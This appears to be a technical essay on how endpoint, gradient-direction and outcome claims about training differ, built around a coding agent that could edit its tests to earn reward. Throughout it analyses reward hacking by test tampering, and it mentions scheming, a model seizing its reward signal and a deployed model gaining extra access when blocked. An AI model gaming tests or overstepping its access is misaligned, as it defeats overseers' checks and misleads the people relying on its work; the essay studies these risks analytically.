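# Endpoint claims and gradient-direction claims about what training produces

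## Two kinds of claim about what training produces

Modern AI systems get their behavior from training, an automatic process that repeatedly adjusts a program's internal numbers so that it scores better on some objective. Nobody writes the behavior by hand, so predicting what a system will be like requires reasoning about the training process. Some people make an *endpoint claim*, that the best possible solution to the training objective would have a certain property. Others make a *direction claim*, that a training update pushes the model from its current state toward that property. Both appear in arguments about AI risk, such as those that training will produce systems that pursue reward for its own sake, or schemers, which perform well in training as a means to gain power later. An *outcome claim* is about what a particular training run of limited length will actually produce.

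### How training changes a model

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, is a neural network, which is a very large calculation. It takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The calculation uses adjustable numbers called *weights*, often billions of them, and θ stands for the full list. Two networks of the same design differ only in θ, and training means changing θ.

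The first stage, *pretraining*, typically starts from random weights. The network predicts the next token in enormous amounts of text, and a number called the *loss* measures how wrong the predictions are. *How a model got its weights* explains that the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the text is "I like my coffee with cream and sugar", a model that gave "sugar" a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.7 on that token, and a model that gave it a probability of one in twenty has a loss of about 3. Training lowers the average loss over many texts.

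To reduce the loss, the training program computes its *gradient*, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if each weight alone changed slightly. It then shifts all the weights a small distance in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, and repeats. The *learning rate*, α, scales the step. Because the gradient describes only the slope at the current weights, we distinguish a *local optimum*, which no small change to the weights can improve, from a *global optimum*, which no change of any size can improve. *Chapter 3 Policy Gradient Methods*, a set of Harvard course notes, gives the standard guarantees. If the loss is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), gradient steps of a suitable size approach the global optimum. Most objectives in reinforcement learning are not convex, and there the method may find only a stationary point, where the gradient is zero and the steps stop.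 The method still works well in practice.

In *reinforcement learning*, which comes after pretraining, the model makes attempts of its own, and each attempt receives a number, the *reward*. Researchers call the model in this setting a *policy*, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines as a function from each state to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model the state can be a prompt and the action a whole response. Because the policy's choices are partly random, its quality is an average. The *expected reward*, J(θ), is the mean reward that a model with weights θ would earn over the training tasks and over its own chance choices. Training now climbs:

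θ ← θ + α ∇J(θ)

Here ∇J(θ) is the gradient of J at the current weights.

Between pretraining and reinforcement learning, developers usually add instruction tuning, in which the model imitates examples of good answers. Lambert describes more elaborate recipes for several 2026 models, whose developers trained separate specialist models with reinforcement learning and then trained one final model to match them. The Chinese model Kimi K3 had nine such specialists. Reinforcement learning for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 took 147,000 GPU hours, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining, and its share of compute is larger in newer models.

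In all these recipes, reinforcement learning begins from a model that already has broad abilities, whereas the policy in a textbook example starts random. Developers often want to preserve those abilities, so many subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities drift from those of the starting model. The penalty changes the objective and therefore the optimum. Many recipes for reasoning models omit the penalty.

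### A coding agent and its tests

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands. Suppose a developer gives one a code repository and a description of a bug. When the agent finishes, a suite of tests runs, and the reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The agent can earn a reward of 1 by fixing the bug or by editing the tests so that they pass whatever the code does.

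*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) lists modifying or deleting tests among the known ways to get reward without doing the work. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) reviewed attempts by one of its own models on training tasks and found that 3.69 percent involved tampering with the tests. Those attempts passed 47 percent of the time, against 60 percent for the model overall, perhaps because agents tamper mostly when a task is already going badly. The example here assumes a less protected environment, in which editing the tests works.

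*Policy-gradient* methods, the family behind most reinforcement learning on language models, estimate ∇J(θ) from the agent's own attempts. Write π_θ(y) for the probability that the agent makes the complete attempt y at a given task, and R(y) for the reward that y earns. Expected reward on the task is the sum of π_θ(y) R(y) over all possible attempts. Only π_θ depends on the weights, so

∇J(θ) = Σ R(y) ∇π_θ(y) = Σ π_θ(y) R(y) ∇log π_θ(y) = E[ R(y) ∇log π_θ(y) ]

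The middle step uses the rule that the gradient of a quantity's logarithm equals the quantity's gradient divided by the quantity. The E in the last expression stands for "expected value", an average over attempts, which the training program can estimate by having the agent try the task several times. ∇log π_θ(y) is the direction in which the weights must move to make attempt y more likely. It is multiplied by the reward R(y), so the update makes rewarded actions more likely in proportion to their reward.

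Most implementations first subtract a *baseline* from each reward, such as the average reward of the other attempts at the same task. This makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its expected value. The Stanford course notes *2. Policy Gradients* point out that, with a baseline, the update makes actions less likely when their results are worse than expected. Suppose the agent tries one task four times: two attempts fail, one fixes the bug and one edits the tests. The rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1. After subtraction, each failure has a weight of −2/3, and the fix and the edit each have a weight of +2/3. Nothing in the arithmetic distinguishes the fix from the edit. Gui makes the general point that training reinforces whatever satisfies the reward, just as it would reinforce a real solution.

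### The three claims in symbols

To compare the claims, we can treat a property as a measurable quantity φ(θ) of a model with weights θ. For the coding agent, let φ(θ) be the share of attempts in which it edits the tests, over a fixed set of tasks. The Qwen Team's 3.69 percent is one measurement of such a quantity. The benchmark *SpecBench* (2026) measures a different φ, the gap between an agent's pass rate on tests it can see and its pass rate on held-out tests that combine the same features. Every frontier agent does about as well as possible on the visible tests, yet the gap persists, and it grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the code.

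Now let θ* be weights that maximize J. An endpoint claim is a statement of the form

φ(θ*) ≥ c

for some threshold c. With c at one tenth, it means that the agent with the highest possible expected reward edits the tests in at least a tenth of its attempts. Its truth depends on the reward, the tasks and the range of models under consideration. The starting weights, the learning rate and the number of updates do not enter. If several models tie for first place, the claim has to hold for all of them, and here a tie is easy to imagine: an agent that solves every task and an agent that edits the tests every time would both earn 1 on each attempt.

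A direction claim concerns θ_t, the weights after t updates:

φ(θ_t + α ∇J(θ_t)) > φ(θ_t)

A gradient-direction claim is about the next update, for example that it will make the agent edit the tests more often. For a small step, the change in φ is approximately α ∇φ(θ_t) · ∇J(θ_t). The claim is therefore true when the dot product is positive, which means that the direction that raises reward fastest is less than ninety degrees from the direction that raises test-editing fastest. Real updates use a noisy estimate of ∇J, so in practice the claim is about the average update. It also applies to only one setting of the weights, so it can be true at θ_t and false a thousand updates later.

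If a run starts at θ_0 and stops after T updates, an outcome claim is a statement about where it stops:

φ(θ_T) ≥ c

One claim about the outcome of training is that the developer's final agent will edit the tests in at least a tenth of its attempts. The sampled attempts and the order of the data depend partly on chance, so a careful forecaster will usually attach a probability to such a claim. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call the corresponding skill "predicting training". Someone with this skill can tell from a run's setup what the resulting model will be like in a given respect, either during the run or, better, before it starts. Researchers can already predict pretraining loss reasonably accurately from the model's size and the amount of computation. Biderman and colleagues argue that work on predicting most other properties has barely started.

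### Optimized for, optimal for, optimizing for

Ordinary wording makes these claims easy to confuse. In a comment on Alex Turner's *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), an essay about existential risk from AI, the researcher Lawrence Chan distinguished a policy that is "optimized for X" from one that is "optimal for X". An agent is optimized for passing tests if a training process repeatedly changed it in ways meant to raise its pass rate, but it is optimal only if no possible agent would pass more. Chan thought many people had confused the two without noticing, and so had treated the output of an optimization process as the solution to the optimization problem. Chan did not reject reasoning about global optima, which can be valuable as long as people don't mistake them for what training produces.

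Chan also distinguished a third idea, a policy that itself chooses actions in order to get X. This describes how the policy works internally, and it doesn't follow from either of the other two descriptions. The thermostat Lambert uses to introduce reinforcement learning illustrates the difference. It receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and through trial and error it may learn to turn the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. Training has then optimized that rule for reward, and in a suitable room the rule could even be optimal for reward, but it refers only to temperature. Conversely, a policy that plans badly might choose every action to get reward and still receive very little.

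"Optimal for X" thus describes θ*, while "optimized for X" describes how a model such as θ_T was produced. One candidate for φ is choosing actions in order to get X, and people make endpoint, direction and outcome claims about it. Whether an agent chooses actions for this reason is much harder to measure than how often it edits tests, since two agents can edit tests equally often for different reasons.

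### Why the outcome claim matters for safety

People use θ_T, the final weights, and deploy θ* only if training reaches it. An update does no harm until someone uses the resulting model. A developer that uses the agent internally before training ends also has reason to worry about earlier weights, but a claim about those weights is an outcome claim about a shorter run.

Neither of the other claims settles the outcome without further premises. The final value of φ is its starting value plus all the changes along the way:

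φ(θ_T) = φ(θ_0) + [φ(θ_1) − φ(θ_0)] + … + [φ(θ_T) − φ(θ_{T−1})]

A direction claim gives the sign of one bracket. If every bracket is positive, it follows only that φ ended higher than it began. Suppose the agent edits the tests in 0.1 percent of attempts at the start, and each of 1,000 updates raises the rate by 0.0001 percentage points. The direction claim is true at every step, but the run ends at 0.2 percent, far below the 10 percent threshold. Now suppose the agent enters reinforcement learning with a rate of 30 percent, and every update lowers it slightly until the run stops at 15 percent. The outcome claim is true because the final rate is still above the threshold, although the direction claim was false throughout.

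The endpoint claim is about θ*, which does not appear in the sum. A run can stop long before the weights come near θ*, or settle at a local optimum, so an agent may finish with no tendency to edit tests even where the best-scoring agent would edit them constantly. The reverse can also happen. If the developer reliably penalizes any attempt that edits the tests by more than the attempt's reward, the best-scoring agent never edits them, but the agent at the end of a short run may still do so in a fifth of its attempts.

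## What an endpoint claim needs in order to describe a trained model

An endpoint claim describes a real trained model only if five premises hold. The developer must have trained on the objective and data that the argument assumes. The property must hold at every optimum, or at least at the one that training selects. The network must be able to represent that optimum. Training must come close to that optimum, and policies that score almost as well must share the property.

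### The objective behind the reward

A developer may describe the coding agent's objective as fixing bugs, but the training program only checks whether tests pass, so an argument that the optimal agent fixes every bug is about an objective that wasn't used in training. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real bug reports with tests, and for 22.4 percent of them found a patch that passes the tests but behaves differently from the reference fix. A stronger attacker raised the share to 57.8 percent. Rajan also compared 873 attempts used in training an open coding agent with the reference fixes, and a review by a language model classified 6.9 percent of them as wrong fixes that the tests had rewarded.

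Environments can also contain ways to earn reward that no task description mentions. Gui investigated repositories that still held history from after the bug report, so an agent could look up the real fix instead of working it out.

Developers are sometimes mistaken about the objective they trained on. In a 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let reward code see the model's written reasoning in about 8 percent of reinforcement learning episodes. Anthropic tries to keep that reasoning out of the reward, partly because rewarding it could distort later safety evaluations. The same error affected two earlier models. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a separate, much smaller error near the end of training for one of them. One commenter doubted that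 the larger error mattered, since the affected episodes were mostly office and computer-use tasks, where the reward should depend only on whether the model finished the job. Someone replied that a grader with guidelines about good behavior would naturally mark down a stated intention to cheat. If so, the optimum for those episodes included keeping such intentions out of the written reasoning, which nobody could have predicted from the intended objective.

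### Ties for first place

Ties like the one between an agent that solves every task and an agent that always edits the tests are normal when the reward is pass or fail. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that every policy whose responses all pass earns an expected reward of 1, and that there are infinitely many such policies if at least two different responses pass.

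Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, wrote that simply maximizing reward unavoidably collapses a language model into a degenerate distribution. This is true of the optimum when one response has a higher reward than all others, because the best policy then gives that response every time. But with a pass/fail reward, a policy that spreads its probability over a thousand correct answers scores the same as one that always gives one of them. Models trained on pass/fail rewards do often lose diversity, as Dymetman notes, but the reward alone cannot explain the loss.

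If only some of the models that tie for the best score have the property, an endpoint claim needs an argument that training reaches one of those. Without further terms in the objective, which model training reaches depends on the starting weights and the path training takes from them. With a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the objective itself determines which of the tied models is best.

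### How the penalty moves the optimum

The usual penalty is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Write π_ref for the starting model, also called the reference, and r(y) for the reward of response y. The penalized objective is

J_β(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), with KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

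The number β sets the strength of the penalty. For any β above zero, one policy is best:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, or in short π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman gives a short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula for π* gives r(y) = β log Z + β log[π*(y) / π_ref(y)]. Putting this into the objective, the π_ref terms cancel and leave

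J_β(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π*.

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to 2007 work in control theory and to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics, and notes that people who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. Korbak and Perez interpret it as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

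Suppose a task allows two responses, honest work with a reward of 0.8 and an exploit with a reward of 1.0, and the starting model exploits with probability 0.001. Without a penalty, the optimal policy always exploits. With a penalty, the formula multiplies the starting odds of exploiting by exp(0.2/β). At β = 0.1 that factor is about 7.4, and the optimal policy exploits about 0.7 percent of the time. At β = 0.02 the factor is about 22,000, and it exploits about 96 percent of the time. The two responses are equally likely near β = 0.029. Whether the optimal policy usually exploits therefore depends on β, which is often missing from arguments about optimal policies.

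The result changes again if the exploit earns no more reward than honest work. Dymetman shows that, with a pass/fail reward, the optimum approaches the starting model conditioned on passing as β shrinks toward zero. The failures disappear and the passing responses keep their relative proportions. For example, a coding agent might start out fixing the bug in 50 percent of attempts, passing by editing the tests in 1 percent, and failing in the rest. When β is very small, the optimum would pass almost every time but edit the tests in only about 2 percent of attempts.

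Some training methods also change the reference during training. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) proposes measuring the penalty from the recent version of the model that generated the data, so each stage of training has its own optimum. In the two-response example, if β stays at 0.1 and each round reaches its optimum, which then becomes the reference for the next, every round multiplies the odds of exploiting by 7.4. The exploit rate goes from 0.1 percent to 0.7, 5, 29, 75 and then 96 percent, so five rounds at β = 0.1 reach the same rate as one round at β = 0.02. An endpoint claim about a penalized run therefore has to specify the reference as well as β.

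### Rewards that are almost right

Developers often get the reward from a *reward model*, a second network that learns to predict human judgments. A policy that maximizes this model's score can be bad even if the model is accurate on test data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves this in terms of *regret*, which is how much true reward a policy loses compared with the best policy. A sufficiently low expected error on test data guarantees low regret, even in the worst case. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model can meet that level and still lead to a policy with large regret. This happens mainly because optimization changes which responses the policy produces, and the reward model may be less accurate on the new responses. The paper reports similar problems when a penalty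 holds the policy near its starting point.

A variant of the two-response example shows how this happens. Suppose the exploit has a true reward of 0 but the reward model scores it at 1.0, while correctly scoring honest work at 0.8. The starting model exploits only once in a thousand attempts, so the reward model's average error on the starting model's responses is just 0.001, regardless of β. At β = 0.1, the optimum still earns a true reward of about 0.79, but at β = 0.02 it earns less than 0.04.

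### What the network can represent

The formula for π* gives the best of all conceivable policies, but the network may be unable to match it. Zhang calls a target policy *realizable* if some setting of the weights produces it. If no setting does, the best available policy under the penalized objective is the one with the smallest KL(π ‖ π*), and Dymetman shows that this policy can be quite different from the target.

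Dymetman's illustration has five possible responses, of which the first three pass. The starting model gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, so with a very small penalty the ideal policy has probabilities close to 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0 and 0. One candidate policy passes 93 percent of the time and divides its passing responses in the same proportions as the ideal policy. Another passes 98 percent of the time but puts 88 percent of its probability on a single response. For small enough β, the second scores higher because its pass rate is five points higher, which outweighs everything else. If a network could represent only those two policies, the best policy it could reach would lose most of the diversity that the ideal policy fully preserves.

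Limits on the network can also break a tie between fixing bugs and editing the tests. The hardest bugs may be too difficult for any network of a given size to fix, while editing a file is easy. If so, the highest-scoring agent the network can represent edits the tests on those tasks.

### The value gap

The premises about closeness, that training nears the optimum and that near-optimal policies share the property, are really one condition. Let J* be the highest expected reward of any policy the network can represent, and let J_without be the highest expected reward of any that lacks the property. The *value gap* is the difference between them:

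Δ = J* − J_without

If a run ends less than Δ below J*, the resulting model has the property, because it scores more than J* − Δ = J_without, and no policy that lacks the property scores more than J_without.

An example shows how demanding this is. Suppose the reward is the share of tests that pass, and the agent can edit the tests in 2 percent of tasks. In those tasks, the best honest work earns 0.5 and an edit earns 1, so editing adds 0.5. The best agent that never edits therefore gives up 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 in expected reward, which is the value gap. Now suppose a run ends 0.03 short of the optimum. The agent might never edit and lose the other 0.02 through ordinary mistakes, or it might edit at every opportunity and lose the whole 0.03 through ordinary mistakes. The endpoint claim is true and the run came close to the optimum, but we can't infer from this whether the agent edits tests.

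If the run finished closer, we could infer more about how often the agent edits. An agent that edits in a fraction f of its attempts at the editable tasks falls at least 0.01 × (1 − f) short, so one that finishes 0.004 short must edit in at least 60 percent of those attempts.

The value gap is different from the share of tasks with a loophole. Every SWE-bench task in Rajan's study has a reference fix, so an agent that always found a correct fix would earn full reward without exploiting anything. Among all conceivable policies, the gap is therefore zero, no matter how many tasks accept wrong patches. It is positive for real networks only because they cannot solve every task honestly, and for a fixed set of tasks it should shrink as networks solve more of them honestly. This is a reason to expect endpoint arguments about cheating to weaken on old tasks as models improve, though developers also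 keep adding harder tasks.

In practice nobody knows J* or J_without for a large model. A pass/fail reward caps J* at 1, so a run that scores 0.9 is at most 0.1 below J*. A developer can make J_without known by building tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. A model that follows the instructions gets no reward on these tasks, so J_without is zero and any reward shows that the model used an exploit.

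With a KL penalty, the relation between score and behavior is exact. Rearranging Dymetman's identity shows that a policy's shortfall in penalized reward equals β KL(π ‖ π*). *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) states the same result for tasks with many successive decisions. In the two-response example at β = 0.02, a run that ends less than 0.018 short must exploit more than half the time, but a run that ends 0.03 short could exploit as little as a third of the time. Since the divergence equals the shortfall divided by β, a run with a weaker penalty must end closer to the maximum penalized reward to give the same guarantee about its behavior.

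### What convergence theorems assume

Some reinforcement learning theorems guarantee convergence to an optimal policy, and people sometimes cite them to justify treating a trained agent as optimal. The classic ones apply to *tabular* methods, which store a separate number for each case instead of using a neural network.

*Value iteration* keeps a table with one entry V(s) per state s, an estimate of the future reward that the best policy could collect from there. It repeatedly updates the entire table:

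V(s) ← max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

Here P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. Each sweep multiplies the largest error in the table by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, fifty sweeps leave at most about half a percent of the original error, whatever the table initially contained. The method needs the reward and the transition probabilities for every action in every state. It finds a distant reward because each sweep includes all the actions that lead there, even those no agent has taken.

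*Q-learning* works from experience, without knowing the transition probabilities. Its table has an entry Q(s,a) for each pair of state and action, and after taking action a in state s the agent adjusts that one entry:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) ]

*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the conditions under which the table converges to the true optimal values with probability 1. The numbers of states and actions must be finite, and rewards must be bounded. The agent must visit every state-action pair infinitely often. For each entry, the learning rates must add up to infinity, so that the estimate can move any distance, and their squares must add up to a finite number, so that the noise averages out. A rate of 1/n on the nth visit meets both conditions.

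The last condition matters most here. An agent that never tries editing the tests never updates the entry for editing, so the theorem can't be used to predict what it will do. To meet the condition, a designer has to make the agent keep taking actions that look inferior. Singh et al. describe this as the tradeoff between exploitation, which uses the best action known so far, and exploration, which may reveal a better one.

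A language model has too many possible responses for training to try them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible responses of 1,000 tokens. The model gives each one a probability above zero, so it would produce them all with unlimited time, but real runs are short. If the agent edits tests with probability one in a trillion on each attempt, a run of a billion attempts has about one chance in a thousand of containing an edit. An exploit that never occurs earns no reward, so no policy-gradient update reinforces it. Policy-gradient methods have their own convergence theorems, with different conditions, but those don't guarantee that a real run will include the exploit either. The same problem affects the argument that a capable agent must end up seizing control of its reward signal because nothing else would score as high, since the agent may never try this during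 training.

### Where endpoint reasoning helps

Developers can use endpoint reasoning to inspect an objective before they train on it. One policy that scores very well and behaves badly is enough to show that the objective is flawed, and developers can look for one without predicting what training will produce.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a small example of such a flaw. An agent moves between a common state worth 0, an intermediate state worth −1 and a goal worth a large amount, say 20. It must pass through the intermediate state to reach the goal, and it then returns to the common state, where each attempt to leave rarely succeeds, say one time in a hundred. Always heading for the goal earns about 0.19 per step on average. If the designer, knowing that the intermediate state is useful, assigns it 1 instead of −1, staying there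 forever earns 1 per step, while heading for the goal earns about 0.21. Staying is then the best policy, but under the true reward it earns −1 per step, the worst possible average. Marklund and colleagues proved that a common way of learning rewards from human choices can produce this error when people choose with later benefits in mind. The designer has reason to change the reward even without knowing whether a particular agent would learn to stay.

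*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a paper on the language model MiMo, describes a "hack agent" that automatically searches coding environments for such flaws before training. The agent found many exploits that the MiMo team had not seen during training and that the team's existing cleanup had missed. The team repaired the environments and repeated the search until the agent found no successful exploit in any of them. This makes it less likely that an exploit remains, but a more capable model trained in the same environments could still find one.

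Endpoint reasoning can also help rule out behaviors that training could have rewarded. Before training Mythos Preview, Anthropic checked whether seeking power or gathering resources would help a model score highly in any of its environments. No environment rated highly on these criteria, and a manual review of the highest-rated ones found nothing concerning. If power-seeking never helps a model earn reward, a high training score is no reason to expect the model to seek power.

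But such a check covers only the rewards, and a model can generalize from harmless training to harmful behavior elsewhere. Mythos Preview occasionally did concerning things in use, such as gaining extra access when something blocked its way. Anthropic thinks rewarded exploits may have contributed, but it attributes the behavior mainly to accidental generalization, which it would not expect to show up directly in the training data.

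## What a claim about update direction says, and what it leaves open

A direction claim such as "training pushes the agent toward editing tests" is too vague to check until someone specifies the update, the weights it starts from and the tasks on which we count edits. It needs no premises about ties for the best score, how close training comes to that score or what the network can represent, because it doesn't mention an optimum.

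### The rate of change

Let L(θ) be the quantity that training lowers. In pretraining it is the prediction loss. In reinforcement learning it is the expected reward with its sign reversed, plus the penalty for drifting from the starting model if there is one. An *optimizer* is the rule that turns the gradient of L into a change in the weights:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − α P ∇L(θ_t)

P stands for the optimizer's rescaling of the gradient. Plain gradient descent leaves the gradient as it is. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of its recent size, so that weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones. (Adam also averages over recent gradients, which the formula leaves out.)

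With this rescaling, the earlier approximation for the change in φ over a small step becomes

φ(θ_{t+1}) − φ(θ_t) ≈ −α ⟨∇φ(θ_t), P ∇L(θ_t)⟩

where the angle brackets denote a dot product. Per unit of learning rate, φ therefore changes at the rate −⟨∇φ, P∇L⟩, and a direction claim says that this number is positive. Standard optimizers choose P so that a small enough step lowers L, but nothing similar holds for φ. Two optimizers can both lower the loss while moving φ in opposite directions.

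The claim has to specify each symbol in the formula. The gradient can come from one attempt, a batch, or the average over all the attempts the agent might make. If the agent fixes a bug in one attempt and edits the tests in another, the update from the first attempt makes fixing more likely and, since probabilities add up to 1, may make editing less likely. The update from the second makes editing more likely. A claim about the batch is about the sum of these two updates.

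The claim must also specify the model's weights, the tasks that produce the gradient, and the tasks on which we measure φ. The same update could increase test-editing on hard bugs and reduce it on easy ones. In reinforcement learning, the data that produce the gradient are harder to specify, because they are the model's own attempts and change whenever the model does.

A complete direction claim might read: "From the weights after 500 updates, the average Adam step on the developer's current tasks raises the agent's test-editing rate on these 200 held-out tasks." A researcher could check this by taking the step many times from the same saved weights, with fresh attempts each time, and counting test edits before and after.

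### How far real updates follow the average

Arguments about direction usually concern the true gradient, but a training run uses an estimate of it from a limited number of attempts. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured how good these estimates were for simulated robots learning to move. Standard methods at the time used about 2,000 observed actions per update. The team compared these estimates with an approximation of the true gradient based on ten million actions. The directions were nearly unrelated, sometimes with zero or negative correlation. The estimates got worse on harder tasks and later in training, but the agents kept improving.

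Noise is also large in language-model training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model using batches of 64 to 4,096 prompts, with eight responses to each prompt. Up to 1,024 prompts, the length of the gradient fell roughly as one over the square root of the batch size, as expected if the estimate is mostly noise, which averaging cancels. Above 2,048 prompts, the decline slowed.

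Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, give an approximate formula for how well an estimate from B attempts lines up with the true gradient g:

E[cos(ĝ_B, g)] ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

The cosine is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. The noise scale ν measures how much single-attempt estimates vary relative to their average, and c is the cosine between that average and the true gradient. With c = 1 and ν = 10,000, a batch of 100 attempts gives an expected cosine of about 0.1 between its gradient estimate and the true gradient, and a batch of 10,000 gives about 0.7.

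If c is below 1, larger batches cannot raise the expected cosine above c. The value of c can be below 1, for example, when a method reduces noise with a second network, called a critic, whose predictions of future reward are slightly wrong. The average update then differs from the true gradient, and a direction claim can be true of one and false of the other. Wei and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the noise scale that grows in proportion to the number of actions in a task, which suggests that long agentic tasks may need much larger batches.

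Noise also makes directions hard to measure. *GradAlign* (2026) scores training problems by how well their gradients line up with the gradient on a separate set of validation problems. Each score is in effect a direction claim about one problem, with φ as validation reward. Two sets of scores computed from independent samples had a correlation of only 0.30 with 32 responses per problem, and 0.79 with 512.

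A weak average direction can determine the result of a long training run. Suppose each update raises the test-editing rate by 0.001 percentage points on average, with independent random variation of about 0.01 points. Only 54 percent of updates raise the rate. After 100 updates, the average gain is 0.1 points and the random variation is just as large. After 10,000 updates, the average gain is 10 points and the random variation is only 1 point. This calculation assumes that the average stays the same for all 10,000 updates, and a claim about the direction of one update does not establish that.

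### From rewarded behavior to a motive

A policy-gradient update makes a rewarded attempt more likely on the task where the agent made it. Since all tasks share the same weights, the update also changes behavior in other contexts, but the reward does not specify how.

The claim "the gradient pushes toward motive M" adds an interpretation of why the agent acts as it does. An agent might edit a test because it wants the reward, because it believes the user cares only about passing tests, or because it has a habit of editing whichever file an error message mentions. In all three cases, the agent could make the same attempt and receive the same reward. To get from "this update makes editing more likely" to "this update makes the agent care more about reward", we need a reason to think the update strengthens the desire for reward more than the belief or the habit.

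Several such claims may be true together. The update changes every weight that affects the probability of the attempt, so if two processes both contributed to an edit, it can strengthen both. To tell the two processes apart, researchers need a φ on which they differ. For example, researchers could tell the agent that nobody will run the tests. An agent that edits for reward would have no reason to edit, while one that edits out of habit would continue. An update can measurably raise or lower the rate of editing under that instruction, although the result would be hard to interpret if the agent disbelieved the instruction.

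### Adding up the updates

Putting the dot-product formula into the sum of changes over a run gives

φ(θ_T) − φ(θ_0) = Σ_t [ −α_t ⟨∇φ(θ_t), P_t ∇L_t(θ_t)⟩ + e_t ]

Here L_t is the loss on the batch at step t, and e_t is the error from treating the step as very small. A direction claim covers only one term. The other terms have different weights, different batches and often a different learning rate.

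Every update can raise the test-editing rate and the total increase can still be small, because the steps can shrink. Suppose the first update raises the rate by half a percentage point and each later update raises it by 90 percent as much as the one before. The total increase can never exceed 5 points, however long the run. Developers commonly lower the learning rate during training, which shrinks the steps. Using the average reward of a group of attempts as a baseline has a similar effect, because a group with identical rewards produces no update, as Wei and colleagues note. Once an agent passes every attempt at a task, that task stops changing it, even if 30 percent of the passes come from edited tests.

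The effect on φ can also level off while the weights keep changing. A change in log-odds that raises a probability from 50 to 52.5 percent raises a probability of 99 percent by only about a tenth of a percentage point. If the agent can edit the tests in only 2 percent of tasks, its overall editing rate can't exceed 2 percent, even though every update may bring it closer to that limit.

Updates from other tasks or a later stage of training can undo the change. A penalty can do this within a single update. In the earlier two-response example with β = 0.1, the optimal policy exploits only about 0.7 percent of the time. At that optimum, the reward still pushes toward more exploiting, but the penalty exactly offsets that push. The claim that the reward pushes toward the exploit can therefore be true at every step while the exploit stays rare.

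A further limit applies to behaviors that are rewarded only when complete. Suppose an exploit has three parts, such as finding a hidden file, changing it and disabling a check that would detect the change, and the agent does each independently with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. If only the full combination earns extra reward, the gain in expected reward is proportional to p₁p₂p₃, and the rate at which it rises with p₁ is proportional to p₂p₃. If the agent never does the other two parts, this rate is zero, so the exploit's reward does not reinforce the first part. If all three probabilities are one in a thousand, the rate is a millionth of what it would be if the first part earned the same reward by itself. The full exploit would occur once in a billion attempts, so a real training run would probably never reward it.

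Such behaviors are still possible. Training might teach the agent to find hidden files because doing so helps with honest work, and pretraining may already have supplied the rest of the behavior. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has considered this objection in the case of scheming. But anyone who claims that updates lead step by step to a complex property has to explain what each step gains.

### Two features that share credit

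The sign of a direction can reverse even when optimization works perfectly. Consider the loss

L(θ) = ½ θᵀAθ − bᵀθ, with A = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]] and b = (1, 0.8)

This loss is convex and has one optimum, and gradient descent converges to it from any starting point if the learning rate α is below about 1.05. The gradient is Aθ − b, so the first update from θ = 0 is αb, which raises both coordinates. The gradient is zero at the optimum, θ* = A⁻¹b ≈ (1.47, −0.53). So if φ is the second coordinate, the first update raises it above 0, but its value at the optimum is about −0.53.

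With a learning rate of 0.1, the run goes as follows.

| Updates | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Share of possible loss reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 28% |
| 11 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 84% |
| 64 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 95% |
| 200 | 1.34 | −0.39 | 99.7% |
| limit | 1.47 | −0.53 | 100% |

The second coordinate rises for 11 updates, then falls, and goes below zero at the 64th. A developer who stopped the run after 84 percent of the possible improvement would get the model with the highest second coordinate.

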